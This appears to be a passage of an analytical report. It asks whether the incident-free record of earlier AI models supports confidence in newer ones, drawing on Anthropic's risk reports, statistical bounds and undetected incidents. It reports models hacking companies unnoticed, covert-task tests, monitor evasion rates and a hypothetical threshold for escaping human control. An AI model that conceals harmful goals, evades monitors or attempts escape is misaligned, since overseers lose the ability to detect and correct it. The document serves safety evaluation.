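In April 2026, Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models because the jump to Claude Mythos Preview was larger. It also had less confidence in its experiments on deliberately misaligned models, because they had used much weaker models. The report contained no table of numerical thresholds. Anthropic said only that it would probably redo the analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result.

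The company rated its best-aligned model the riskiest so far. It added that a much more capable model with similar behaviour would probably be riskier still, so safeguards have to improve faster to keep the risk low. In the regression, this means a positive slope unless work on safeguards speeds up.

Anthropic's company-wide report in February rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". The June system card for Mythos 5 still gave the rating as "very low", after Anthropic corrected a summary that had said "low". The rating rose to "low" in August.

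The August report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. It still argues partly from earlier models, saying that the company trained them in similar ways, saw no severe and pervasive misalignment in them, and believes it would have noticed any. Its other arguments draw on tests of the new models and evidence from training.

Anthropic attributes the worse grade to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Axios reports that the improvement in Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, which by itself should have made the old record count for more in August than in April.

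An assessor can reasonably raise a risk grade because of uncertainty alone. In the earlier mixture of a shared hazard and a break, raising the prior chance of a break from 10 to 25 percent barely moves the 95 percent bound but doubles the 99 percent bound. The most likely hazard barely changes, but the assessor can no longer rule out some higher hazards.

For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic kept the core of the August argument. It found nothing in the new model's behaviour to suggest more risk than Mythos 5 posed. This argument assumes that the new model is no worse than the old one, so even a perfect record for Mythos 5 could support confidence in Mythos 5.1 only up to the assessor's confidence in that assumption. Anthropic also conceded that its evidence was somewhat weaker because Mythos 5.1 had seen less internal use than Mythos 5 had by August.

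### Past deployments as evidence about safeguards

OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, listed past deployments among the possible evidence that safeguards work. A claim that safeguards work seems easier to carry over to a new model than a claim about a model's goals, because a developer can reuse the same filter or sandbox.

However, a safeguard's failure rate depends on what it has to stop. In OpenAI's July 2026 case, sessions with models that stopped at the sandbox's limits were weak evidence of how well the sandbox would withstand an hour of determined attempts. A deployment record is better evidence for a safeguard if other attackers have tested it just as hard.

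The developer also has to know which safeguards were on during the earlier use. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those exchanges can't show that the filters work. They are some evidence about the model without filters, but contractors doing paid work are a poor sample of people who might try to build a weapon.

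### Checking the size of a step

The argument from earlier models requires a developer to know that the latest step was small. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. The 95 percent interval for each score is about ten points wide. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the whole trend once and that growth had not stayed faster afterwards. Mythos Preview had still jumped well off the earlier trend, and a developer learns of such a jump only after training the model.

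An average can also hide a large increase in one ability. METR tested Mythos 5.1 over ten business days before its release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic. In findings that Anthropic published, METR described a result on one AI research task as consistent with an above-trend increase in specific capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate long research projects. If a route to catastrophe depends on one skill, the increase in that skill matters more than the increase in the index.

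Some tests no longer register progress. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". That assessment concerned automated research, but the same problem arises with any test on which two models both get full marks, because their scores can't show whether the gap between them is small.

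Outside review is limited by what the reviewers can see. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report and published two versions of its review, one based on the text it originally received and one anticipating Anthropic's revisions. It recommended that readers use the original, which shows its judgment before the company responded. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. An incident-free record depends on the same condition, which outsiders usually can't check.

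### Whether the decisive model differs in kind

The disagreement over old records is part of a wider one about whether AI progress is continuous. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it no longer expects human-level AI to arrive in a single leap. It sees the first such system as one in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

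Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that many of the problems that would make a superintelligent system lethal will probably not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. If so, developers would have to succeed on their first attempt at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure would kill everyone before anyone could correct it.

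Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the first critical attempt has to succeed. But he expected researchers to learn a great deal about it from earlier experiments and failures.

Yudkowsky expects most of the danger to come from failures that only the newest model can commit (hazard b in the earlier split), rather than from shared failures (hazard a). Christiano's position is compatible with a large b, as long as weaker models show milder forms of the same failures. Neither view implies that the models released so far would have caused a catastrophe, so the clean record gives almost no reason to prefer one view over the other, however many hours it contains.

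Milder failures provide better evidence, but both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. Models attacked real companies without causing a catastrophe, which is the sort of warning that people who expect continuity hope for. But Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. In its report on Opus 4.6, the company had been reassured that problems seen in deployment had generally also appeared in testing. The incidents weaken that argument more than they weaken the general case for learning from earlier models. Afterward, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour and found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common across its production models over time.

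Even if capability grew smoothly, the incident-free record of earlier models might not predict how the next one would behave. Suppose a model would attempt to escape human control only if its chance of success were above 90 percent, and that this chance is 70, 80, 88 and 94 percent in four successive generations. Capability rises steadily, but the first attempt comes in the fourth generation. The best reply is that models would misjudge their chances, so some weaker model would try too early and fail, but this would serve as a warning only if someone noticed the failed attempt.

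### Incidents that nobody notices

The statistical methods so far have assumed that the developer would know about every catastrophic incident. Suppose instead that people notice an incident caused by generation i with probability dᵢ. Noticed incidents then occur at a rate of dᵢhᵢ, and the chance of seeing none is

e^(−(d₁h₁T₁ + d₂h₂T₂ + d₃h₃T₃ + d₄h₄T₄)).

Setting this to 5 percent gives

d₁h₁T₁ + d₂h₂T₂ + d₃h₃T₃ + d₄h₄T₄ ≤ 2.996.

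If dᵢ is one half for every generation, every bound doubles. The effect is different if only the newest model can hide what it does. The next table shows this case, in which people notice every incident caused by the first three models.

| Chance of noticing an incident caused by the fourth model | Bound from its own record (per million hours) | Bound from all four, equal hazards | Bound from all four, hazard doubling |
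|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0092 |
| 50% | 0.060 | 0.0032 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.0033 | 0.013 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 0.0033 | 0.013 |

The newest model's own hours need no discount for a change of model, but they do need one for poor detection. If only 1 percent of incidents are detected, 100 million hours count as one million, and the model's own record provides little more evidence than it did on release day. The bounds pooled from all four models barely change, because they now depend almost entirely on the older models' hours. They also assume a fixed relation between the old hazards and the new one, which is hardest to defend for a model that has just become able to hide incidents.

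Developers have missed serious incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models hacked unsuspecting companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and in a second letter the office asks whether the company can now affirm that there were only three incidents.

If someone had assumed those runs were free of incidents, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 21 incidents per million runs, which is the same as the observed rate of three in 141,006. The correct 95 percent limit is about 55 per million if the review found every incident, and about 110 if it could be expected to find only half. These incidents were not catastrophes, but they show that a record can look clean because nobody has checked it.

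A mass-casualty attack would be much harder to overlook, though investigators might not trace it to a model. Delay is the more serious problem, because the harmful act could happen during one model's hours of exposure and the catastrophe during a later model's. The routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers include a model hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupting the data used to train its successors.

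Suppose the catastrophe follows the act after an average of twelve months, with exponentially distributed delays. If the fourth model has been in steady use for two months, only about 8 percent of the catastrophes it has set in motion would have happened by now. Its 100 million hours would count as 8 million, and the bound from its own record would be 0.38 per million hours instead of 0.03. For an older model used steadily for a year and retired a year ago, the share would be 77 percent. The newest model's record is therefore the least informative per hour, even if people notice every catastrophe when it happens.

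### Could earlier models have hidden anything?

Anthropic replies that its earlier models were too poor at concealment for this to matter much. In the pilot, it gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful one to carry out secretly. When the model reasoned in writing, it never kept the secret task out of its reasoning. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and said that better prompting might improve the results.

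By April 2026 Anthropic had made this the first step of its argument from experience. It held that models up to Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide consistent harmful goals across a high volume of use. High volume makes such goals much harder to hide. If a model acted on one a thousand times and people had only a 1 percent chance of noticing each act, the chance that every act went unnoticed would be about 1 in 23,000.

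The same calculation gives a single act a 99 percent chance of escaping notice. Anthropic recognised this limit in the pilot, where it claimed less reassurance about harm from one-off actions than about schemes that need long, careful execution.

The reply works best as an argument about training. If the older, weaker models would have revealed harmful goals and did not, their training process probably doesn't tend to produce such goals. A new model from a similar process then probably lacks them too, even if it could hide them. This assumes that the older models lacked harmful goals because of how they were trained. If they lacked them because they were too weak to pursue any goal consistently, a stronger model might have them.

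An hour with an older model counts as dᵢhᵢ/h_new of an hour with the newest model under perfect detection, where dᵢ is the share of the older model's incidents that are detected, and hᵢ and h_new are the two models' hazard rates. A weak model has a high dᵢ because it is bad at hiding incidents, but it probably also has a low hᵢ because it can do little harm. If 90 percent of its incidents are detected and its hazard rate is a hundredth of the newest model's, each hour with it counts as only 0.009 of an hour.

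The gap between models in concealment has also begun to grow. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its first model to outperform Mythos Preview on tests of covert ability, including LinuxArena, where it did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well. Anthropic had meanwhile switched to a stronger monitoring model. Mythos Preview had evaded the earlier monitor in 15 percent of attempts, while Mythos 5.1 evaded the newer one in 22 percent without written reasoning and 13.9 percent with it.

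Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better able to undermine oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its release. These figures support that conclusion fairly well, but the reply now also depends on the monitor having improved, whereas for Opus 4 it was enough that the model was bad at hiding. A developer that wants to count these hours towards its next model will have to show that detection has kept up again.
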